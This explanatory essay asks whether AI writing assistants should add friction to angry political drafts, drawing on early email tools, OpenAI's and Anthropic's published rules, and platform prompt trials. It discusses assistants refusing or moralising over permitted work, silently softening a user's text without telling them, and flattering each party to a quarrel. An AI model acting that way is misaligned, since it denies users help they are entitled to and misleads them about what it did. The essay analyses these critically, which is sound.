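# Should AI writing assistants add friction when people draft angry political messages?

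## What can an AI assistant do with an angry political draft?

An AI writing assistant is a program that drafts or edits text at a user's request, either in a chat window or inside an email program, phone keyboard or social media app. People sometimes use one to write about politics while angry, for example in a post about a mayor, a letter to a member of parliament or a reply to a neighbour who votes the other way. The assistant's developers have to decide whether it should simply edit the text or also add friction. Friction means anything that makes sending a message slower or more deliberate, such as a question, a warning, a delay or an extra click.

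Take an invented case. A resident pastes this into a chat window and asks the assistant to polish it:

> Councillor Holt is a disgrace. She took money from Brightwater Homes to close our library. I'm furious and you should be too. Vote her out in May.

The four sentences are an insult, a factual accusation, a statement of feeling and a call to vote. A reporter or a court could check only the accusation, and even that is unclear, because the resident may mean a bribe or a campaign donation that Holt openly declared. The spelling and grammar are already fine. Polishing means improving the wording without changing the tone or meaning, but this draft has little left to improve except its tone.

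The assistant has at least seven options. The table runs roughly from the least to the most that each one asks of the writer.

| Response | What the resident might get back | Cost to the writer | Can the writer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish as asked | "Councillor Holt is a disgrace. She took money from Brightwater Homes to close our library. I'm furious, and you should be too. In May, vote her out." | None | Yes |
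| Soften silently | "Councillor Holt's decision on our library disappointed me. Please remember it when you vote in May." | No time, but most of the message | Only by comparing the two texts |
| Polish and add a note | The polished text, plus "The second sentence reads as an accusation of bribery, so check that you can support it." | A sentence to read | Yes |
| Offer a second version | The polished text, plus "Councillor Holt owes us an explanation of her dealings with Brightwater Homes. I'm furious. Vote her out in May." | Reading both and choosing | Yes |
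| Ask a question first | "Was the money a bribe or a campaign donation, and how do you know?" | An answer, before any text arrives | Yes |
| Propose waiting | "This is ready. Do you want to look at it again tomorrow before you post it?" | Up to a day, if the writer agrees | Yes |
| Refuse | "I can't help with a message that attacks a named person." | All of the help | Yes |

Silent softening means making a draft milder without being asked and without telling the writer. It is hard to rank by how much time or effort it demands from the writer. It takes no time, so it isn't friction in the ordinary sense, yet in this example it removes both the accusation and the fury. Writers can ignore a note or take a refused draft to another program, but they can't object to a change they haven't noticed.

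The drawbacks also depend on where the assistant runs. In a chat window, it can only suggest waiting, since the resident can copy the text and post it a second later. An assistant inside an email program could hold the message back.

### Anger, incivility, hate speech, defamation and threat

Which response makes sense depends on what is wrong with the draft, if anything is, and here people often run several things together.

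A message can be angry without being uncivil, and uncivil without being angry. "I'm furious and you should be too" isn't rude to anyone, while a person could call Holt a disgrace quite coldly. Researchers usually measure incivility as toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion, and they usually score it with a classifier (a program that sorts or scores text). AI editing can apparently remove much of a message's hostility while leaving the strength of feeling recognizable. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B polish messages with an instruction to keep their meaning. Classifiers trained on human writing then ranked the polished messages by emotional intensity 93% as well as they had ranked the originals, but by toxicity only 42% as well.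 The comparison is rough because the intensity figure comes from tweets and the toxicity figure from a separate set of comments.

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group defined by something like race, religion or sexuality. Laws and platform rules differ on the details, but the Holt draft contains no such attack. The confusion comes partly from the broader word "abuse". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online comments, used a definition of abuse for one collection of Reddit posts that covers attacks on a person, on an identity group, and on a group defined by affiliation, such as a political party or a profession. That definition is reasonable for sorting Reddit posts, but it also covers the Holt draft, which attacks a named individual, and many election leaflets. A developer who treated everything under it as hate speech would obstruct ordinary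 campaigning.

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, made to others, that harms the person's reputation (a later section covers the legal tests). A statement can be defamatory without being rude. "Councillor Holt accepted a payment from Brightwater Homes in return for closing the library" is calmer than the resident's sentence, but if it is false it is arguably worse, because the edit has turned a vague accusation into a plain allegation of bribery.

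A threat expresses an intention to do someone harm. "Vote her out in May" doesn't do that, because it only urges people to vote against Holt. Adding "or we'll be waiting outside her house" would make the draft a threat, and polishing the wording wouldn't fix that.

So the accusation gives an assistant some reason to add a note or ask a question, but anger alone doesn't obviously justify doing anything. Softening the tone of the whole draft would leave the accusation unchanged.

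### How an assistant differs from a platform

Much of the research on friction comes from social media platforms, including a trial in which Twitter asked people to reconsider hostile replies before posting them. An AI assistant differs from a platform in several ways, only some of which strengthen the case for friction.

The resident chose the assistant and asked it for help, whereas people don't generally ask a platform for its opinion of a post. This gives the assistant more licence to comment on the text, as an editor would. The request also limits the assistant, because the resident asked for better wording and not for a verdict on the message. A platform also has readers to consider, because it publishes the post and they are its users as much as the writer is.

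The assistant also receives the draft in private, often well before the resident decides whether to publish it. The resident might post it to a neighbourhood group, email it to Holt, or delete it and feel better. The assistant usually can't tell which. A platform shows its warning after someone has pressed the button to post, and it can count how many people then edit or withdraw the post. The developer of a chat assistant can rarely do the same, so it is much harder to learn whether a warning helped.

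An assistant can give reasons specific to a draft, whereas a platform typically shows everyone the same notice. For example, the assistant can point to the second sentence and explain its concern. If the writer replies that "it was in the council's register of interests", the assistant can revise its suggested edit accordingly.

An AI assistant has no control over what happens to a message after it is drafted. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposed an opt-in "AI civility toolkit" that would help users with framing before they post, and a detector of personal attacks that would influence how the platform ranks posts. A writing assistant already does something close to the first, but it can't do the second because it doesn't rank posts.

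Chen and Chen point out that writing assistants are now built into email clients, messaging apps and phone keyboards. There the software may well have access to the recipient's name and the moment of sending, and findings from platforms carry over more easily to that setting than to a separate chat window.

### Early warnings in email

Software that reacts to heated messages is older than social media. *Smokey* (Spertus, 1997) describes a prototype for recognising "flames", as abusive messages were then usually called. The messages were political comments sent through the feedback forms of a media watchdog, a conservative site and a site critical of Newt Gingrich. The prototype was meant to let recipients put off reading the worst messages. In a test set, it correctly identified 98% of the harmless messages and 64% of the flames, though the set contained only 28 flames.

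In Spertus's study, only 12% of the flames contained swearing, and more than a third of the messages with swearing were not abusive, so searching for swear words would have been a poor way to find flames. Spertus also told the human raters not to count an insult as a flame if sender and recipient both disliked its target. By that rule, the Holt draft is a flame if it goes to Holt's supporters, but not if it goes to neighbours who already want her gone. An assistant can't apply the rule unless it knows who the recipient is.

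Three years later, in 2000, Qualcomm put the warning on the writer's side with MoodWatch, a feature of its email program Eudora. In the manual for a later version, Qualcomm (2004) compared it to a spell checker. MoodWatch scanned each word and phrase as the user typed, underlined the offensive ones, and displayed one, two or three red chili peppers beside the Send button. Clicking Send on an offensive message brought up a warning with two choices, "Send Anyway" and "Cancel". According to Low End Mac, a website about Apple computers, users could choose from three sensitivity levels for the warnings or turn them off.

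The research behind it came from David Kaufer, an English professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Flaming*, Kaufer (2000) described the method, which was to collect messages from a newsgroup where people traded insults for sport and build a dictionary of some 3,000 hostile phrases. The worst phrases counted even if they appeared only once, while others counted only when they made up a large enough share of the text. A supervisor who emails "When is the report coming out?" to an employee already ashamed of being late may hurt them more than any swearing would, and Kaufer thought no program could catch that. He also held that such monitoring had to be voluntary.

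Users quickly found mistakes in the warnings. In Salon's *How stupid can an e-mail program be?* (2000), the journalist Peter Sussman reported that the top warning, three chilies, described a message as "the sort of thing that might get your keyboard washed out with soap". The program gave three chilies to a vocabulary email about the word "coxcomb" and to a quotation from George W. Bush, then the Republican presidential nominee, insulting a reporter, but it gave none to some racial slurs. In a message that Horn (2000) quoted on a mailing list that October, the linguist Lynne Murphy said she got three chilies for typing the song title "Cigarettes will Kill You", which contains threatening words but isn't a threat.

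The most telling example for political writing is in *Inventory / $@#%\*!!!*, an interview in the magazine *Cabinet* (Kastner and Kaufer, 2004). MoodWatch gave three peppers to "The doctor examined his tongue" and none to a sentence calling the reader a liar, a cheat and "a disgrace to the human race". The Holt draft, which insults and accuses in clean language, might well have passed too. Current language models are far better than a phrase list at telling a song title from a threat. But part of Kaufer's problem was missing information about the people involved, which even a better model lacks unless the writer provides it.

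Kaufer also recalled a law professor who got a chili for writing in an email that an author's view "masquerades as" another. The professor took the chili as advice not to send the message and was furious. Kaufer had meant the feature to make senders aware of how their words might come across, but some evidently felt judged.

Google's Mail Goggles, by contrast, ignored the words. Google (2008) launched it that October as an optional experiment in Gmail. Anyone who switched it on had to solve a few simple sums after clicking Send, by default only late at night on weekends. Users had 60 seconds, according to Rediff's *Drunk-proofing e-mail*, and if they failed, the email stayed in the mailbox. The default schedule therefore missed insults sent during the day and held up kind notes sent late on weekends. Jon Perlow, the engineer who wrote the feature, introduced it with stories about messages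 to an ex-girlfriend and a crush. Arithmetic is a plausible test for drunkenness but a less plausible one for anger, since many angry people can still add. None of these accounts of MoodWatch or Mail Goggles measured whether people sent fewer messages they regretted.

### Friction by choice, and chatbots in arguments

Designers use the term "positive friction" for obstacles that help the people they slow down. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sorts these into four kinds. The first, "saving me from myself," helps people keep to their own goals in a hot state, when strong emotion leads them to choose differently than they would when calm. Typical tactics are waiting periods and timeouts. The second kind interrupts automatic habits. The third prompts people to do something they would otherwise put off, and the fourth gives up efficiency to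 make room for exploration.

The paper offers a classification but no experiment, and the boundaries between its categories are loose. It classes a Google tool that prompts people to reconsider harmful comments as stimulating action, though many readers would have expected self-control. Its account of self-control is still useful because it assumes a person with a clear goal and a real motivation to change. Someone who switched on Mail Goggles had shown both, but the resident with the Holt draft has shown only a wish for better prose, so calling a pause "positive" in that case needs further argument.

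Some people ask chatbots for this kind of restraint. Caswell (2026), in *This ChatGPT prompt stopped me from sending an angry message*, described a prompt for slowing down an emotional reaction before replying in an argument. Sandle (2026), in *AI wants the last word*, called chatbots "argument coaches" and observed that the time between having a reaction and expressing it is no longer entirely private. Mehrotra (2026), in *The AI-hooked younger generation is sourcing chatbot help even for in-person talks*, reported that young people also use chatbots for dating, texting and even face-to-face conversations, and that experts worry the habit could erode trust in one's own judgement. These are journalists' accounts, mostly of private life, and they don't show how often people bring political quarrels to chatbots. Older estimates that Chen and Chen cite suggest that AI help was unevenly spread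 by late 2024, appearing in about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and under 3% of Reddit posts. If that pattern has lasted, AI-edited anger may be more common in letters of complaint than in the social media posts that most studies examine.

A chatbot can also make a quarrel worse by agreeing too readily. *超七成受访者曾被AI"哄"得很舒服* (王, 2026), a *China Youth Daily* report on flattery by AI, describes a woman in Beijing who asked a chatbot to judge her arguments with her boyfriend. It found fault with him, but when she put the same question from his point of view, it found fault with her. In the newspaper's survey of 1,334 people, 45.7% agreed that talking to AI leaves people surer they are right in a conflict and less willing to repair it, while 25.6% disagreed. One woman's experience and a poll of opinions can't establish the effect, but they point to a risk that MoodWatch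 never posed. A chatbot may tell a resident that the Holt draft is fair and then tell Holt that it is unfair.

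## What do AI companies tell their assistants to do?

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave. It has no rule on angry political drafts, but the 27 October 2025 version's rules on editing, political persuasion and unrequested advice imply that the assistant should polish the Holt draft, leave the anger in and perhaps add a short note about the accusation. OpenAI has since revised the document several times, most recently on 29 October 2026, but the newest version probably leads to much the same answer.

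### Which rules a user can override

In the 2025 version, OpenAI gave each instruction one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the assistant should follow the one with more authority. Messages have levels too, so a request from the user ranks below an instruction from the company that built the app.

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | A rule that bears on the Holt draft |
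|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Don't write political content designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group |
| System | OpenAI | Comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | OpenAI or the app's developer | On legal questions, give information but no definitive advice |
| User | Also the user, by asking explicitly | Don't change parts of a text that the user didn't ask to change |
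| Guideline | Also the user, by implication | Point out when a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals |

For example, a user who asks an assistant to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI wrote that it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic".

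That preference limits OpenAI's own defaults more than other companies' products. The maker of an email program could instruct the assistant to propose a calmer version of every heated message, and that instruction would outrank a user's objection. OpenAI argued that developers who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. This is plausible for chat apps, which people can easily switch, but less so for an email program that their employer chose.

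### Changing the text and commenting on it

The rule that comes closest to covering requests to polish a draft is about "transforming" text, which includes translating and reformatting it. Under this rule, the assistant should change only what the user asked it to change, though in a chat it may point out that further changes are warranted.

OpenAI illustrated this with a coding example. A user asks for type labels on a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that makes it start its search from zero, so it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. In a chat, the recommended reply adds the labels, leaves the bug in place and explains it underneath. If another program will use the output directly, the reply adds the labels and doesn't mention the bug.

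Suppose the assistant treats the accusation against Holt like the bug. In a chat window, it would give the resident the polished text plus a note, but behind a "polish" button in an email program, it would return only the text. This is odd, because the email program is where a warning could most easily reach someone about to press Send. A developer can solve this by giving the assistant a separate channel for warnings, much as one of OpenAI's examples does for clarifying questions.

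All this depends on what the user means by "polish". The assistant should also address what a user implies, and some people who ask for polish want to sound more measured. OpenAI's general advice for ambiguous requests was to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question, and usually to attempt the task and state any assumptions. Here the assistant might return the polished text with a line such as "I kept your tone, but I can make it calmer."

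Asking questions before helping is harder to justify. In its rules on illicit requests, OpenAI also wrote that the assistant should never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. By the same reasoning, the assistant can fairly ask "Was the money a bribe or a campaign donation?" to improve the sentence, but not to decide whether to help the resident.

Silently softening a message breaks the editing rule. It also breaks an honesty rule that the assistant should be forthright about its actions and shouldn't withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding. But both are user-level rules, so a developer can explicitly override them. A root-level rule stops the assistant from quietly applying a developer's instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked those instructions as confidential. A developer could therefore apparently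 have the assistant soften people's messages in secret. OpenAI noted that some intentional deception violates its usage policies, which it can enforce by acting against the developer's account.

### Politics, insults and accusations

OpenAI generally allows political persuasion. Its assistant may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, and it may criticise or support any politician in text meant for a broad audience. The root-level ban applies to content designed to manipulate the views of specific individuals or demographic groups. For example, the assistant should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic anxieties to stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain.

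The Holt draft addresses a general audience, so it is permitted. It would be closer to prohibited if the resident asked for a version that exploited pensioners' fear of isolation.

It is less clear whether the rules allow a letter to Holt herself. One of OpenAI's examples of forbidden content is a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, a request that specifies a target but no trickery. Read literally, the ban might then cover a constituent's letter urging one councillor to change her mind, though OpenAI can hardly have meant that. The usage policies are similarly unclear. As OpenAI summarised them in the Spec, they prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including political messaging at scale. One resident's "Vote her out in May" post is campaigning in the everyday sense, though it isn't messaging at scale.

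By default, the assistant was to avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals", but a user could lift this default with an explicit instruction. A short, balding computer science professor who asks for a roast should get one. But when a user complains that a coworker types slowly, the assistant shouldn't volunteer sarcasm about the coworker. In both examples the assistant would make up the insults, whereas "disgrace" is the resident's own word for an elected official. The examples also don't settle what the assistant should do if the resident asks for a nastier version, because Holt, unlike the professor, didn't volunteer to be the target.

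OpenAI allowed the assistant to translate, summarise or correct the grammar of user-supplied text that it would not write from scratch. OpenAI reasoned that the user already has the material and that many simpler tools can check its spelling. The assistant still must not add new disallowed content or improve plans for something illicit, so this exception probably wouldn't cover a draft threatening to wait outside Holt's house.

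There is less guidance on the accusation than on the insult, although the accusation is the bigger problem. The 2025 version has no separate rule on defamation. OpenAI did list inaccurate and damaging information about a person among the risks it wanted to reduce, but it treated this as an error by the assistant, whereas here the user makes the claim.

The nearest example is a user who wants content that makes a competitor look bad. Refusing on the assumption that the content will be false counts as a violation, so by analogy the assistant shouldn't presume that the resident is lying about Holt. But the recommended reply offers to write about the strengths of the user's own product. This offer is at least open, but it still replaces an attack with something milder, and it doesn't help a resident who has nothing to sell. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026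 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The bribery claim could well be such a premise, but the notes don't give the new wording.

### When the assistant may bring up the writer's own interests

The best support for friction in the 2025 version is the guideline "Highlight possible misalignments". If a conversation seems to be heading against the user's broader, long-term goals, the assistant should note this briefly and respectfully, then accept whatever the user decides.

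In OpenAI's main example, a user who is sick of being passed over for promotion asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. In the recommended reply, the assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income, and pauses before drafting anything. OpenAI counts writing the letter straight away as a violation. This is stricter than the guideline itself, which only calls for a brief note.

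This example is only a limited guide to the resident's case, because the user in it had told the assistant about those goals, while the resident has told it nothing. If the resident had mentioned applying for a job at the council, a reminder would be just as reasonable. Without such information, the assistant has only OpenAI's general assumption that people have a weak preference for things like kindness and the pursuit of truth. OpenAI described these assumptions as subtle defaults that must never override even an implicit instruction from the user. Without that limit, the assumption about kindness could justify a comment on almost any insult. The assumption about truth is a better reason to mention the accusation than the assumption about kindness is to mention the anger.

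Other rules discourage the assistant from making unsolicited comments. It must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", so it shouldn't slow the resident down merely to make local politics more civil. It breaks the rules if it opens with ethical questions when a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, or if it tells someone who wants help with algebra to turn off the television in the background. Refusals should never be preachy.

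OpenAI also addressed the timing of warnings in a set of examples on physical danger. If a user on a video call walks away from a pan on a lit stove, the assistant should say nothing until dark smoke appears, and then speak up. Cooking and politics are very different, but a warning triggered by anger alone seems similar to warning the user before there is any smoke.

The resident can still ask the assistant whether the post is fair. Under the rule against sycophancy, the assistant should then give constructive criticism, and it shouldn't change the facts to suit the person asking. A chatbot that sided with each party to a quarrel in turn, as the one in the *China Youth Daily* report did, would probably break that rule.

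The position changes again if the assistant can send the email itself. OpenAI classed sending email as a side effect in the outside world, and it wanted assistants to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. When an assistant asks for confirmation, it should state what it will send and to whom. The reason to pause here is that sending is hard to undo, so it applies equally to a polite message sent to the wrong person. OpenAI also warned that too many confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A warning on every angry draft might well have the same effect.

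### The October 2026 version

OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The revision therefore groups the rules under five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

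Two of these values, human agency and care, bear directly on friction, but neither settles whether an assistant should add it. OpenAI describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Polishing the Holt draft exactly as asked respects the resident's choice, but a note about the accusation might help the resident understand that choice better. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who presumably include Holt.

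Newsroom America reported that OpenAI also added a default to follow relevant social norms, and a section on using context such as earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. The section on context could matter more in practice, because an assistant that remembers the resident's job application has a specific reason to speak up, and without that memory it could only guess.

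The revision also drops most style rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The 2025 version's guidelines against condescension and unprompted personal comments were in the style chapter, so they may have been deleted or moved. Still, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new text similar to the old in both philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. An angry post that makes an unproven accusation against a named politician is one such difficult case.

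### Anthropic's constitution and the limits of written rules

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It mostly explains reasons, with firm rules for a few high-stakes matters, so it gives less specific guidance on editing. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and also care about their long-term well-being. The document lists moralising when nobody asked as a fault of over-cautious assistants. On contested political questions, Claude should by default treat people across the spectrum fairly and keep its own opinions to itself.

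Anthropic also considers it dishonest for Claude to deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. That would rule out silently softening a draft as a way of partly refusing the request. It less clearly applies to a model that softens a draft because it sincerely takes "polish" to mean "make this nicer". OpenAI's editing rule is more useful in that case because it forbids unrequested changes whatever the reason.

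Both companies leave the final decision to the user, discourage unrequested lectures and allow an assistant to raise a concern. Neither says how serious or how poorly supported an accusation must be before the assistant should mention it.

Written rules also don't show how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, but adds that it is partly a target and not a claim that OpenAI's models already behave this way perfectly. Chen and Chen's polishing experiment shows that a model can soften a text without being told to, but they used a Meta model, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's models follow its rules.

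## Do platform prompts to reconsider change what people post?

OpenAI and Anthropic both let an assistant raise a concern about a draft, but doing so is only worthwhile if some writers act on it. The best evidence on this comes from social media. Several platforms have used a prompt to reconsider, which is a request, shown before posting, to review text that a classifier has flagged. When Twitter tested one on more than 200,000 users, they softened or didn't send about one in six flagged messages, and they responded less as they saw more prompts.

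### The Twitter trial

Twitter began testing the prompt on iPhones in May 2020, paused the test and restarted it in February 2021, according to 9to5Mac's *Twitter relaunches 'review before you tweet' prompt on iOS* (2021). *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) covers six weeks of that second round, from 26 February to 8 April 2021. The trial included 219,052 users. Users entered the trial the first time the classifier flagged a reply they wrote, and Twitter then randomly assigned them either to see the prompt from then on or never to see it.

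The prompt applied only to replies in English to another user. A classifier that Twitter had trained on human-labelled tweets estimated how likely each reply was to contain a threat, a personal attack, sexual harassment or something similar. If the estimate reached a set threshold and the user clicked "Reply", Twitter showed them the text again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send the tweet unchanged, edit it or delete it. Nobody saw more than two prompts in a day.

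Before the trial, the team had five outside annotators label each tweet in a sample that met these criteria. For 95% of the 1,929 labelled tweets, a majority of the annotators called the tweet toxic. Twitter was therefore mostly prompting people about messages that strangers also found rude, and seldom about angry but civil ones.

Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.2 in the control group. They sent about 201 replies of all kinds, compared with 199 in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. So there was no sign that the prompt drove people out of conversations.

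The prompt is easier to judge by following 100 of them. *Reconsidering Tweets* gives the share of messages that users sent, cancelled or revised, and Katsaros and colleagues also labelled 100 revised tweets by hand to see what had changed. Combining the two gives roughly this:

| What happened to the message | Out of 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| The user sent it unchanged | 69 |
| The user cancelled it | 9 |
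| The user revised it and made it milder | 8 |
| The user revised it, but it stayed as offensive | 13 |
| The user revised it and made it worse | 1 |

About 17 in 100 prompted messages improved, if every cancellation counts as an improvement. Some cancellations may not be improvements. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledged that a person responding to abuse might see the prompt as an obstacle to defending themselves. In a separate check, outside annotators read 1,113 revised tweets and judged 34% of them not offensive by majority vote, or about 7 messages per 100 prompts.

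Many revisions did very little. In 23% of the hand-labelled sample the text hadn't changed substantively, and in 18% the writer had only masked a swear word, for example with asterisks. Other writers abbreviated the swear word or swapped one attack for another, and in 3% of the sample the writer added an attack.

Masking also makes the headline figure harder to interpret. Twitter used the same classifier to trigger the prompt and to count offensive replies afterwards. If the classifier missed a masked insult, the count would have fallen even though the insult was still there.

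The drop was only 6.4%, despite 17 improvements per 100 prompts, mainly because most offensive replies didn't qualify for a prompt. Users in the control group sent 6.2 offensive replies each but wrote only about two that met all the criteria, probably in part because of the limit of two a day.

The effect also faded with repetition. On first seeing the prompt, 11% of users cancelled their tweet, and with each further prompt a larger share sent their tweets unchanged. People who went on to see five or more prompts had responded to their first one much like everybody else, so the decline wasn't simply due to habitual offenders seeing more prompts. Katsaros and colleagues suggested a partly benign explanation, which is that people who had learned from the prompt may already have been holding back their careless messages, so the ones that still triggered it were more deliberate. They still recommended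 changing the prompt's wording and design over time.

There is some evidence of that kind of learning. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer users in the prompted group wrote a second flagged tweet and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. In their discussion, Katsaros and colleagues give the second figure as 20%, but their table shows 8,232 prompted users against 9,450 in the control group, which is 12.9% fewer. Some prompted users may have learned only to mask their swear words before clicking "Reply", which would lower the count of flagged tweets just as restraint would.

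People replying to prompted users were very slightly less hostile. Of the replies to flagged tweets, 2.9% were offensive in the prompted group and 3.1% in the control group. That is a relative fall of 5.8%, or two fewer offensive replies per thousand.

Katsaros and colleagues also expected prompted users to delete fewer tweets after posting, because they would regret fewer. They found no difference, with about 18 deletions per user in each group. Deletion is a crude sign of regret, since people delete tweets for many reasons, but the result doesn't support the idea that the prompt spared people regret. The next section covers regret directly.

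All three authors worked for Twitter at the time, and Twitter paid for the research. They reported a failed hypothesis and the revisions that made things worse, which most company announcements don't do. Still, an independent replication would carry more weight, and nobody appears to have published one.

It is also unclear whether X (formerly Twitter) still shows the prompt. Its August 2025 risk assessment for the European Union lists safety measures from the previous year, including prompts with official election information and automatic support messages for users who post potentially depressive content (X, 2025). It doesn't mention a prompt about offensive replies, but a list of recent measures wouldn't necessarily include a feature from 2021.

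### What companies report about their own prompts

Twitter released the prompt to English-language accounts in May 2021. According to WHYY's *Want to send a mean tweet?*, the company said 34% of prompted people revised their reply or decided not to send it. The equivalent figure in the trial was 31%, but about 14 percentage points of that came from revised messages that were no milder. Counting everyone who edited or withheld a message can therefore make a prompt look nearly twice as effective as it is.

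The same caution applies to Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours and probably the closest setting to the resident's library post. Its Kindness Reminder appears when a member is about to post a comment that might hurt a neighbour. Nextdoor's *Announcing Our New Feature to Promote Kindness in Neighborhoods* (2019) reported that in early US tests one person in five clicked "edit", "resulting in 20% fewer negative comments". For edits alone to produce that drop, nearly every edit would have had to fix the comment, a far higher rate than among Twitter users.

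Nextdoor later said that people who saw the reminder edited or withheld their post 36% of the time in 2022, up from 35% in 2021. The rate may have held steady because neighbours don't tire of the reminder or because new people kept seeing it for the first time, and an overall average doesn't show which.

OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for news sites, published more detail. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* describes a test that began in May 2020 on sites including AOL, Newsweek and Sky Sports, with more than 50,000 users and 400,000 comments. The software scored comments partly with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. One group saw a message when the software flagged their comment, and a control group did not. Simon didn't explain how OpenWeb assigned people to the groups and gave no margins of error, so this is weaker evidence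 than the Twitter trial.

Of the people who saw the message, 34% edited their comment, 36% posted it anyway, 12% gave up and 18% tried to post it again, either by refreshing the page or as a reply somewhere else. Of the edits, 54% were enough to avoid automatic rejection. That is about 18 repaired comments and 12 abandoned ones per 100, or 30 in total, which looks much better than Twitter's 17.

But the two figures measure different things. OpenWeb's users had a stronger reason to edit, because the site might reject an unedited comment. Simon also counted a comment as repaired if it went to a human moderator, who could still reject it. Across all submitted comments, the test group's approval rate was only 2% to 4% higher than the control group's.

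Simon's examples are more useful here than the totals, because several come from political arguments. One user changed "obama is a pos liar" to "obama is a liar", which removes the vulgarity and keeps the accusation. Another, writing about Chinese imports, replaced "crap" with "stuff" but also dropped a sentence predicting that Democrats would call people racist. The prompt was about offensive language, but the revision also removed some of the comment's political content. A third user put spaces between the letters of a swear word. Another replaced a rant about Democrats with a complaint about censorship, a reaction similar to that of Kaufer's law professor, who took offence at a single chili.

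Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest have used similar prompts, but none had shared detailed findings when Katsaros and colleagues wrote. Tinder added one for private messages in 2021. The public evidence doesn't seem to have improved much since. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) wrote that most public evidence on such measures still comes from company blog posts and press interviews, with few experimental details.

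### Randomised trials on Reddit, Wikipedia and Nextdoor

Reddit's Post Guidance checks a post while the user is still writing it. Volunteer moderators write the rules for their own community, and a rule can display a message, block the post or both. In one large question-and-answer community, for example, users can submit a post only if its title ends with a question mark.

Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested the feature in the summer of 2023 on 97,616 people who started a post in one of 33 communities. Roughly half, chosen at random, had guidance switched on. They submitted 13% fewer posts than the control group (46,522 against 53,500) but had 5.8% more posts survive moderation (24,527 against 23,268). Reddit's automatic moderation tool removed 35% fewer of their contributions, and other users reported them 9.4% less often. Their posts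 also drew more comments and upvotes.

So the friction deterred some people and helped others. On Twitter, the total number of replies held steady, but Twitter's prompt always let users send the message unchanged, while some Reddit rules didn't.

Reddit also showed signs of evasion. Removals by human moderators didn't fall, and among people who submitted at least one post, those with guidance had 17.7% more removals by moderators than those without. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that some users changed a post just enough to pass the automatic check, and moderators then caught it. This is plausible, but guidance also changed who submitted posts, so the two groups weren't strictly comparable.

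Two of the paper's four authors worked for Reddit. A bigger limitation here is that the rules matched text patterns, so they suited requirements such as punctuation and keywords. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave "Be kind" as an example of a rule that would need a machine-learning model. Their trial is therefore good evidence that people will follow a concrete instruction while drafting, but it provides little evidence about requests to calm down.

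A newer Wikipedia test did concern tone. Tone Check warns inexperienced editors when software detects promotional or otherwise biased wording in the text they are adding. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began testing it in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions. In its test plan, the Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* (2025), the foundation committed to pausing any expansion if the share of people finishing their edits fell by 20% or more.

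That didn't happen in the first two weeks. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025), people finished 66.7% of the edits in which they saw the check, against 68.3% of comparable edits in the control group. Editors dismissed at least one warning in 57% of the published edits where the check appeared. Other volunteers still undid these edits less often than comparable ones in the control group, by 5.3% on desktop and 19% on phones.

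These are early figures, and the check had appeared in only 125 published edits. When editors revised the flagged wording, volunteers undid their edits about half as often as control edits, but editors willing to revise were probably more careful to begin with. The Wikimedia Foundation later planned to turn Tone Check on by default for newcomers to all three editions in March 2026.

Asking for something specific may work better than commenting on tone. Wikipedia has a related feature, Reference Check, which asks newcomers to add a source. Neisler, in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, found that people who saw it were 2.2 times more likely to publish an edit that included a source and that nobody undid within 48 hours. In a second test, in November and December 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation again found many more sources and fewer reversals, but also slightly fewer finished edits. Reference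 Check isn't fully comparable with Tone Check, because a missing source is easier to recognise and fix than a biased tone. But the main problem with the resident's sentence about Brightwater Homes is also a missing source.

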